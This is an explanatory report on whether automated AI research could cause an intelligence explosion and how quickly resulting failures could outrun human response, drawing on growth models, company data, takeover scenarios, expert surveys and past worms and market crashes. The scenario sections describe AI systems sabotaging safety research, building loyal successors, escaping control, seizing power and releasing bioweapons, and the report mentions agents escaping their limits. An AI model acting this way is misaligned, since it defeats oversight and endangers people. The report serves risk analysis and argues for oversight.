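Nobody has measured r directly, because AI does not yet do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from past progress by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. This works if progress has been steady. Software and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives an r of about 1, the threshold.

Other estimates of software progress would give very different values of r. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms for the main stage of training had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models. Anson Ho, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated a tenfold yearly improvement across the whole development process. If research effort tripled each year in both cases, r would be 0.8 on the first estimate and 2.1 on the second. The gap is partly because the two estimates measure different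 things. In the example above, the lower value would give roughly 42 months and the higher one roughly 10.

Past progress may also be a poor guide to how productive a workforce of AI researchers would be. The model assumes that a huge number of copies could work together about as productively as human researchers have. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, doubts this. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he finds that additional agents help get through many problems quickly but help much less with a hard one, and that the gains may even stop. This would mean a lower λ in the model.

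Naam extrapolates his results to a billion agents and acknowledges that he has less experimental data than he would like. His finding is also less reassuring about harm than about intelligence, because extra agents speed up work that consists of many fairly easy problems, such as breaking into thousands of poorly protected companies.

### Whether computing power would hold research back

The model assumes that AI researchers could keep improving software without more chips. But researchers use chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power went to experiments and the rest to final training runs.

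Suppose a project takes ten days, of which researchers spend six thinking and writing code and four waiting for experiments. An AI that did the thinking and coding instantly would still take four days, which is only two and a half times as fast. To go faster, it would need fewer or smaller experiments. A better researcher might manage that by choosing more promising tests and learning more from each, so the dispute is about how far good judgement can replace computing power.

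Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle this in 2025 by studying how AI companies' use of researchers and computing power varied with the relative costs of the two, but their results were inconclusive. With Cunningham, they have since proposed a more direct test, in which a company would give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Using AI labour in the experiment would be cheaper, as would asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

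Computing power could also limit how useful a discovery is. Gundlach and colleagues found that better algorithms have helped large training runs much more than small ones. If this continued, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might discover methods they could not fully use until the company bought more. However, Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the finding, which is that companies have been building larger systems every year, giving researchers a reason to look for algorithms that suit them. If computing power stopped growing, researchers might look for different algorithms.

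AI will probably speed up some parts of development more than others, which could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". If two necessary processes each use half of the computing power, reducing one's use to zero only cuts the total in half. Some algorithms also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Progress would stall until AI began to improve the remaining parts.

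A spurt could still be long enough to cause trouble. Three quick doublings would multiply the software level by eight, and a government that needed a year to respond might not act until the spurt had ended. In reality, companies also keep adding chips, and the world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months. A shortage of computing capacity could weaken the software loop without stopping progress.

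### How much research AI already does

Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", with people supervising only at a high level, rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. The company produced these figures itself, using its own models to make the ratings.

Claude's share of the work has increased strikingly, but that share doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the remaining 74 percent at their old pace, the work as a whole would go about 35 percent faster. The true gain could be smaller if Claude leads the easiest work or if experiments cause most of the delay, and larger if Claude also speeds up the work that people lead.

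Other evidence comes from the same few companies. Stan (2026) writes in *The window for action may close* that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. When Anthropic compared AI and human decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models.

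Estimates of how much AI raises productivity depend heavily on workers' self-reports. Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In an earlier METR study, published in 2025, AI reduced software developers' productivity. That result may no longer apply because today's models are much better, but it is a reason to want measurements that don't rely on self-reports.

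Outsiders have few ways to get evidence on the automation of AI research. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, this evidence comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Some governments have passed transparency laws for the most advanced AI, but these do not focus on research automation.

### Whether the loop is strong enough

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used the available data to test whether AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in human labour or computing power. For this to happen with r at 1, a 1 percent improvement in software has to produce at least 1 percent more research effort. Since a 1 percent improvement in software raises the capabilities index by 0.065 points, a one-point gain on the index must increase research productivity by about 15 percent.

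Cunningham and colleagues then estimated the real increase. If Anthropic staff became four times as productive over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, each point added about 9 percent. A 1 percent improvement in software would then produce just under 0.6 percent more research effort, which is too little to sustain an acceleration. They call this a very rough calculation and think the return is rising.

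The result is sensitive to its assumptions. The 9 percent is an average over more than a year. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, each of those points would have added 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Using Ho's tenfold estimate of software progress would lower the threshold to about 7 percent. But if staff were only twice as productive, the average return would fall to about 4 percent, below even that lower threshold. These changes are all within the range of published estimates, so the calculation cannot establish whether AI companies are above or below the threshold.

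Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to measure the loop: the share of a company's research budget spent on running AI systems. With r at 1, that share would have to reach about half under their most favourable assumption, and even 100 percent would fall slightly short under the least favourable. No company publishes the figure. OpenAI disclosed that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, but it didn't give the starting share, so nobody can tell how large it has become.

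Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues implies that it would have to be a little less than twice as strong. He also reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, without the acceleration that its models' scores elsewhere might suggest. Both estimates are based on data available by September, and Naam says he would revise his as the data changed.

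In September 2026, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, Anthropic then gave METR extensive access to investigate. METR found that, as of October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

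*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter TheZvi, reports that METR put the pace of AI R&D at roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version, so outsiders cannot check the part most relevant to what happens next. Cotra, who had since joined METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

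Some sceptics pointed to the missing data, and others argued that Anthropic's spending on computing power had grown even faster than its models' abilities. If so, this spending could explain much of the acceleration, and progress might slow when the spending did. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that a single growth rate cannot establish whether there is a self-amplifying loop, because AI can improve rapidly without one, and a loop can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible. A better test would be whether progress keeps accelerating while computing power grows at a steady rate.

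The acceleration METR found became clear only once it included Anthropic's internal models, which the public had not seen. According to TheZvi, someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) reports that 17 of 25 people interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their most advanced research systems for internal use. If they do, an acceleration could be well under way before anyone outside could see it.

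### From faster capability to faster harm

The most prominent warning that capability gains could outrun any response came from more than 20 researchers on 28 September 2026. In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could compress years of progress into months or less. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity.

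The paper predicts that society will have too little time to adapt to dangers such as AI-enabled pandemics and attacks on critical infrastructure. It adds that people may have little or no oversight of the automated research, and that a modest lead over rivals could become decisive. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos* notes that the paper describes its evidence as preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect. Much of that evidence is the company figures above, so the paper mainly adds expert judgement rather than independent confirmation.

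Its authors know more about unpublished research than most outsiders. Several work for companies that would benefit if people believed their AI was close to a breakthrough, although they are asking governments to supervise and possibly slow that work.

The growth model alone does not show that faster progress would lead to faster harm. Escalation time begins when a failure starts, and a capability explosion may be over by then. The explosion would shorten the time people have to prepare, but it would not determine how quickly a particular failure spreads. A company could double its software level in a month without any failure. Several other conditions would have to hold for an explosion to cause a disaster that outruns any response.

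One condition of the argument is that the acceleration reaches abilities that can do harm. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. They think acceleration is more likely at first in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. Hacking is similar, because an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked. Running an institution or growing a pathogen in a laboratory gives slower and less reliable feedback, so these skills might lag behind.

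Advances in AI research could also spread to other fields. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI able to replace human researchers will compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. But a new weapon has to be built before it can hurt anyone. MK.ru's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026) reports that Chan and colleagues call the effects uncertain, partly because breakthroughs may need new supply chains. Such physical limits hardly affect attacks on software.

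A new capability causes harm only if a person misuses it or the system itself acts against its developer's wishes. If a company keeps its best model private, criminals cannot use its capabilities until they steal it or a rival releases a similar model. Keeping the model private gives much less protection against agents that exceed their authority or try to take control, because they would already be running inside the company. Automated research could give them legitimate access to the code and computers that produce the next generation of models.

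For the argument to hold, defences would also have to fall behind. The same progress could produce tools that find and repair security flaws, and the company with the most capable AI might use it to protect others. But hospitals and power companies would still have to install the repairs, and organisations as slow as most in the Cisco survey would fall further behind as progress sped up.

Finally, everyone who could stop the process would have to fail. An intelligence explosion needs large data centres, which their owners can switch off, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after its agents had escaped their limits. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare for such decisions by placing auditors inside AI companies, setting a speed limit on capability growth and creating a way to shut down dangerous experiments. They also want international agreements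 that would let countries slow down without fear of falling behind. Without such an agreement, a company that paused for three months could fall a whole doubling behind a competitor, so it would have a reason to continue even if it noticed the danger in time.

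## Scenarios and expert forecasts

Growth models describe how quickly AI might improve, but not what happens next. Scenario writers have to fill in the order of events and roughly how long each one takes, so readers can see which steps are supposed to be fast, and why.

### Fast takeovers

The best-known fast scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025), follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In March 2027 its AI becomes better at programming than any human, and by December it is far better than the best humans at every mental task. Kokotajlo and colleagues dated these steps by estimating how long each would take if people did all the research, then shortening the estimate to allow for help from AI. By September 2027, OpenBrain's algorithms improve as much in a week as they once did in a year.

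That month the company's newest model, Agent-4, begins to work against it. Staff notice almost at once, because the model seems to be sabotaging safety research. A committee of company leaders and government officials considers taking Agent-4 out of use but votes 6–4 to continue, because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. December is probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of keeping control.

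The AI causes little visible harm for the next two and a half years. It advises politicians and directs a growing economy of robots and factories, while diseases and poverty disappear. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread silently and then triggers them, killing most people within hours.

In the AI 2027 scenario, the harm becomes impossible to undo about three months after Agent-4 turns against the company but becomes very large only after nearly three years, so the escalation time depends on which part of the definition one uses. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, explains that the AI cannot move against people until it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

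More time might not have saved anyone in this version, because the small committee in charge heard about the danger in October 2027 and chose to go on. The other ending of AI 2027 is the same up to that decision, but then OpenBrain brings in outside researchers and switches to a design whose reasoning they can read. People keep control, although the committee ends up with most of it.

The dates are very uncertain. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think the progress they assign to 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking from about ten weeks to five years. A later start would not necessarily slow the takeover. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later AI Futures Project scenario about rival AI systems, argues that many of the same dynamics would appear in 2030 or 2035, because the course of events depends more on the speed of takeoff than on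 its date.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story in which an AI called Sable, trained by a company called Galvanic, takes over. Sable escapes and expands its resources for some time before it becomes superintelligent. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, they explain that they wanted a plausible version that was especially slow and easy to understand. They say Galvanic could instead have told Sable to improve itself, and the story could have gone straight to superintelligence, without the expansion phase in which people have the best chance of noticing.

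Part of the speed comes from how Sable works. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists two features that AI in Context dropped from its own retelling. Sable has a human-like long-term memory, and it performs better the more machines it runs on. The second feature means an escaped system could become more capable by taking over more computers, without a new training run. AI in Context thinks that more powerful versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough without either feature. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the carelessness of Galvanic, and of humanity at large, one of the weakest points of their story.

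### Slow build-ups and sudden endings

Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes two scenarios, neither of which requires an AI to become superintelligent within months. In the gradual one, people train AI to pursue whatever they can measure. For example, a police force might use it to reduce reported crime, and the number of reports might fall without any drop in actual crime. As such systems take over more of the economy and government, the measurements keep improving while people lose the ability to steer society, without any single moment at which someone seizes power.

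The other ending is abrupt. Some AI systems have come to seek influence for its own sake, and they behave well because that is the best way to keep it. Then a war, cyberattack or natural disaster disrupts their usual conditions. A few systems fail, which creates situations that others never met in training, so those fail too. The influence-seeking systems may now gain more by taking what they can than by behaving well. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure. It can happen quickly even if AI has improved slowly, because people have spent years handing over work that they can no longer do themselves.

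*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence without any collapse. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as taxpayers, workers and customers. If AI can fill those roles, institutions have less reason to care what people want, and people have less power to object. Losses in one area weaken resistance in another. For example, a company that has replaced its staff can lobby a government that no longer needs their taxes. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, one of the paper's contributors says that human disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not, and could come quickly or gradually.

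Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risks. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt event that causes extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made sensible public debate almost impossible, and criminals have turned insecure household devices into networks for attacking infrastructure. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets, distrust hinders efforts to restore order, hospitals and communications fail, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

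This failure takes more than a decade if counted from the first disruptions but could take weeks if counted from the cyberattack, though Kasirzadeh gives no timings and treats the time axis of her diagram as purely illustrative. People who expect slow harm and those who expect sudden disaster could both cite the story as support. The story also suggests that the ability to recover can decline long before the emergency. For example, a government with a good plan for blackouts may still fail to carry it out if nobody believes its announcements.

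The example does not show how much the slow build-up contributed. In Kasirzadeh's theory, a modest disturbance can tip a weakened society into collapse, but the trigger in her example is a simultaneous attack on three continents, which could devastate a healthy society too. She also considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which grew from a local outbreak into a global emergency. But the world recovered from COVID-19, and international connections helped to distribute vaccines as well as spread the virus.

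Among these scenarios, only *AI 2027* puts dates on most of its steps.

| Scenario | Build-up | When people lose control | When large-scale harm occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | 9 months from superhuman programmer to superintelligence | About 3 months after Agent-4 turns against the company | About 2½ years later, with most deaths within hours |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No fixed length, and could be skipped | After Sable escapes | Once Sable is powerful enough |
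| *What failure looks like*, gradual ending | Years | No clear moment | Gradually |
| *What failure looks like*, abrupt ending | Years | During a shock | Suddenly, as failures spread |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | No fixed length | No clear moment | Gradually |
| Kasirzadeh's 2040 example | More than a decade | After the attack on the power grids | In a rapid chain of crises |

### The assumptions that produce speed

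In the oldest kind of takeover story, a single AI starts with almost no resources and quickly goes from harmless to unstoppable. It needs extraordinary skill at hacking or persuasion, because everyone who notices it will try to stop it. An AI in a slow scenario can be much less capable, since people have already given it factories, money and perhaps weapons. But the writer has to explain why people kept handing these over despite years of accidents. The usual explanation is competition, as in *AI 2027*, where the oversight committee carries on because it fears a Chinese rival.

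Copying can also make failures escalate quickly. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, has described a "flash economy" in which the key discoveries leak or are published and AI-run businesses multiply within months, with no single system far ahead of the rest. The businesses bring such large benefits at first that governments hesitate to interfere. By the time the danger is obvious, there are too many to correct, although simple repairs might have worked on each of them if there had been time.

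Whether repairs work also affects how much warning people get. If repairs always work, there is no disaster, and if they never work, repeated accidents may persuade people to stop using the technology. The most dangerous case may lie in between, where repairs work on weaker systems, people become confident and give AI more responsibility, and the repairs then fail on a stronger system. This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's continuity hypothesis, because minor incidents could occur as it predicts and still leave people less cautious. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain responds to the evidence against Agent-4 with quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the cause.

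A detailed scenario can be convincing and still improbable. If a scenario needs five steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has a 33 percent chance. Other sequences might also end in a takeover, so the overall probability of one could be higher. The low probability of any single sequence is a reason to use scenarios mainly to find out what would have to go wrong and who could still have prevented it.

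An earlier scenario, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, provides some evidence of how well such stories predict events. *AI 2027* credits it with anticipating $100 million training runs and American controls on chip exports. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that its technical predictions were remarkably accurate, but say its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and Kokotajlo has conceded this. His weaker record on social effects matters here because escalation depends heavily on how companies and governments respond.

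The technical forecasts in *AI 2027* have also been fairly accurate so far. In the scenario, AI speeds up algorithmic progress by half in early 2026 and triples its pace by January 2027. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026, 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, fits that path, although it covers AI research as a whole, not just algorithmic progress. The scenario's claims about loss of control concern later events and remain untested.

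### How long extinction would take

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate). Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, described the work in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to find such a scenario.

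RAND researchers could not rule out that AI could cause human extinction, but they concluded that it would be extremely difficult. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, they considered nuclear war and climate change unlikely to cause extinction and pandemics a greater threat. The basic obstacle is the number of people and how widely they are spread. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, some of them in remote areas, and the AI would still have to find them. To make the planet too hot for people, it would have to produce powerful greenhouse gases on an industrial scale.

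Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to get help from people while hiding its purpose, and a way to keep running after society collapsed. Acquiring them would probably take a long time and give people chances to notice. *AI 2027* is consistent with this, since its AI spends years building a robot economy before it attacks and hunts down the survivors with drones.

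Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI already in control could cause extinction at any pace, because people could not stop it. A slow extinction is therefore reassuring only if people can still interrupt it, and the obstacles RAND describes matter most before people lose that ability.

*My response to AI 2027* (2025) raises a different objection, that the scenario gives advanced technology to only one side. If AI could design new diseases by 2030, people might also have far better defences against disease. How much these defences would help depends on who controls them. By 2030 in *AI 2027*, the hostile AI directs much of the economy and has captured the government, so it would probably control the defences too.

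A catastrophe short of extinction could happen much faster, because the AI would not have to reach every survivor or keep itself running afterwards. Someone who used AI to spread a dangerous pathogen, for example, would not need a robot economy. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports RAND's view that AI could cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to do so and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

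*AI 2027* illustrates this difference. In July 2027, three years before the AI's own attack, OpenBrain releases a cheap model that can help amateurs design biological weapons. The US government believes that terrorists who obtained its parameters would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. Earlier in the story, Chinese spies spend years infiltrating OpenBrain but then copy another model's parameters in less than two hours, so an alarm would have very little time to interrupt the theft.

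### What researchers expect

Surveys can show how widely experts share the assumptions behind these stories. AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the results of its 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Some respondents considered a version of the intelligence-explosion argument in which technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. Slightly over half gave the argument at least an even chance of being broadly correct, and about three in ten thought it was likely to be.

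The surveys also covered what would follow once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The typical respondent considered a very fast takeoff unlikely but far from impossible. In the 2016 survey, which had 352 respondents, the median estimates were a 10 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of that point, and a 20 percent chance that global technological progress would dramatically accelerate in the same period. In 2022, when 738 researchers took part, the medians for thirty years were 60 and 80 percent, respectively.

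The answers depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When respondents were asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. They also answered before the incidents and the acceleration of 2026. The questions were about the speed of progress, not how long a failure would go unnoticed or how quickly anyone could stop it.

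The Forecasting Research Institute studied why well-informed people disagree so much about AI risk. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, many of whom had excellent forecasting records. The participants spent weeks reading and debating each other's arguments, but their views hardly converged. At the end, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent in the concerned group and 0.12 percent among the sceptics.

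The researchers also looked for events that could happen by 2030 and would change participants' minds. The most useful was a finding by METR or a similar organisation that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. But the participants estimated that learning whether this had happened would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups. Much of their disagreement was about broader questions, such as how quickly societies change and how hard it is to kill everyone, which a single test result would do little to settle.

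The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. When asked about a broader set of extremely bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a median probability of 40 percent and the sceptics 30 percent. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the questions cover different outcomes, but they suggest that many of the sceptics doubted that the danger would develop quickly more than they doubted that it was real. The study had only 22 participants, whom the organisers chose for their opposing views, so it cannot show how common either position is.

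### Common ground between the two sides

Some prominent people on each side later looked for a test that would separate their views. Narayanan and Kapoor met some *AI 2027* authors through Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who had also attended a two-day CSET workshop in July 2025. Participants at the workshop had looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. In November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) set out what the two groups agreed on.

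They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI that could learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expected bottlenecks to prevent a dramatic acceleration of AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view would have failed or stopped being useful if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within ten years, though a more gradual route to strong AGI could still fit their view.

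That test may come too late to guide preparations, because a fast takeoff could already be under way by the time strong AGI arrives and the disagreement can be resolved. The *AI 2027* forecasters had moved their median dates for strong AGI to 2030, 2033 and 2035, and both groups expected the world in early 2029 to look much as it did when they wrote.

Earlier signs are harder to interpret. Both groups think AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor believe such scores reveal little about whether AI can replace workers, whereas *AI 2027* treats some tests of research skill as important evidence. Neither group would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan had earlier said that a fairly general personal assistant that worked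 out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his assessment.

An AI assistant's unreliability would be better evidence about AI's effect on jobs than about the risk of fast failures, because attackers can succeed even when most of their attempts fail. An agent that tried to break into 5,000 companies and failed nine times out of ten would still get into 500 of them.

Kapoor and colleagues were still developing better metrics for telling the two futures apart when they published the statement. In the meantime, both groups thought people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not let current systems run critical infrastructure on their own. They also wanted AI companies to report safety incidents and the latest trends in capability, because rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous whichever group was right about how likely it was.

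## How earlier automated failures spread and were stopped

Ordinary software has repeatedly done damage faster than anyone could respond. These failures provide evidence that hypothetical scenarios cannot, because investigators have established when each one started, how fast it grew, what stopped it and how long repairs took.

### Three computer worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network, without anyone having to open a file. The first worm to cause a crisis began spreading on the evening of 2 November 1988, after Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released it from a computer at MIT. Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) says it reached some 6,000 machines within hours, about a tenth of the internet. That figure is little more than a guess, since the programmer Paul Graham, who says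 he was there when the figure originated, recalls that someone estimated 60,000 computers were online and that the worm might have infected 10 percent of them.

Morris meant the worm to go unnoticed. It checked each machine for an existing copy, but he worried that administrators would fake the signal that one was present, so he made the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. That was far too often, and machines slowed to a halt under the load. Kelty (2010) points out in *The Morris Worm* that this mistake led to the worm's immediate detection and to the repair of the flaws it used.

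Researchers at Berkeley and MIT took the Morris worm apart and circulated fixes within about a day. A friend of Morris had sent out anonymous instructions for killing it, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late to help. Some institutions disconnected themselves for days, according to *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026). The worm destroyed no files, but dealing with it cost between $200 and more than $53,000 per site, according to a US appeals court.

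Code Red spread through Microsoft's web-server software in July 2001. The number of infected machines doubled every 37 minutes, according to IT World Canada's *Slammer was fastest spreading worm yet*. CAIDA, an internet measurement group in San Diego, counted more than 359,000 infected machines in under 14 hours on 19 July. The worm spread this far even though security researchers had published an analysis of an earlier version two days before and Microsoft had released a patch in June. It stopped spreading that night only because it was programmed to switch to attacking the White House website, whose administrators avoided the attack by changing the site's address. Restarting a computer removed the worm, but an unpatched machine could be reinfected, and a second outbreak began on 1 August.

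Slammer, which attacked Microsoft database software on 25 January 2003, was much faster. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. The worm infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes, and about 75,000 in all. Network operators soon noticed the flood of traffic and began to block it, but most of the infections had already happened. In *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), Moore and colleagues call the human response "ineffective".

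Slammer contained no code to delete or steal data, but its traffic alone put cash machines out of service and disrupted flights. Repairs took far longer than the infection. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) recalls that the investment bank where he was on the security team cut itself off from the internet for a week to install a patch Microsoft had released six months earlier.

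### Why worms spread exponentially and then slow down

A worm grows exponentially at first because every new copy starts making copies of its own. It slows down when it runs out of machines to infect. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled this for worms that pick their targets at random. If N machines are vulnerable and I of them are already infected, the number of new infections per second is proportional to:

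I × (1 − I/N)

While I is small, the part in brackets is close to 1, so twice as many infected machines produce twice as many new infections. Once half of the vulnerable machines have the worm, half of the attempts that reach a vulnerable machine are wasted because that machine is already infected, and at 90 percent, nine out of ten are wasted. Moore and colleagues describe the same slowdown in Slammer.

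With Code Red's doubling time, the formula gives about 11 hours to go from one machine to half of the 359,000 and another two hours to reach 90 percent, which is close to what happened. For Slammer, it gives less than two and a half minutes to reach half of the targets and about 30 seconds more to reach 90 percent. Slammer took longer than that because its copies had filled much of the network's capacity and were slowing each other down.

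Slammer spread quickly because the whole program was only 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet of data, which an infected machine could send without waiting for a reply. Code Red spread more slowly because it had to open a connection to each target first.

In 2002, Staniford and colleagues warned that someone could build a worm able to attack most vulnerable machines in well under an hour, possibly in less than 15 minutes. Slammer appeared about five months later. In a column the following month, Bradner (2003) noted that many people were talking about systems that would recognise and block attacks automatically, but that Staniford and colleagues had also shown how hard it would be to react fast enough.

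### Two market failures

Stock markets had automated much of their trading by 2010, but unlike the internet, they had a way to stop everyone at once, because an exchange can halt all its trading.

The joint report by the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, describes the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group started selling $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. Its program aimed to make up 9 percent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms, whose software buys and resells within seconds, bought many of the contracts and traded them back and forth among themselves. This raised trading volume, so the fund's program sold even faster. The futures fell about 3 percent in four minutes and another 1.7 percent in 15 seconds.

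At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange halted trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to recover. A halt interrupts the loop in which falling prices set off more selling, and it gives buyers time to appear. Five seconds was enough in this case, though a group of people could not have discussed a response in that time.

The halt did not cover individual shares, which kept falling. Many firms' own trading systems had paused automatically when prices moved too far. Each pause was a sensible precaution, but together they removed most of the buyers, and some shares sold for a cent. Most shares had returned to realistic prices by 3 p.m.

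That evening, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from their level just before the crash. They could do this because a share trade begins as an entry in a record, and at that time the parties had three days to exchange the shares and the money. Cancelling a trade works less well if the buyer has already resold the shares. It can also discourage people from buying in a crash, since they don't know which of their trades will stand.

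US regulators later introduced trading pauses for individual shares and revised the existing market-wide pauses. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7 percent, and again if it falls 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 but dropped it within a week, after investors appeared to sell faster as prices approached the level that would trigger it.

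Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, had no working automatic stop. According to the SEC's order against the company, a technician failed to copy new software to one of eight servers before trading opened on 1 August 2012. The new software reused a signal that had once activated an old function, which was still on the eighth server. That function no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

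Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not set these messages up as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the 45 minutes, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those too. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders.

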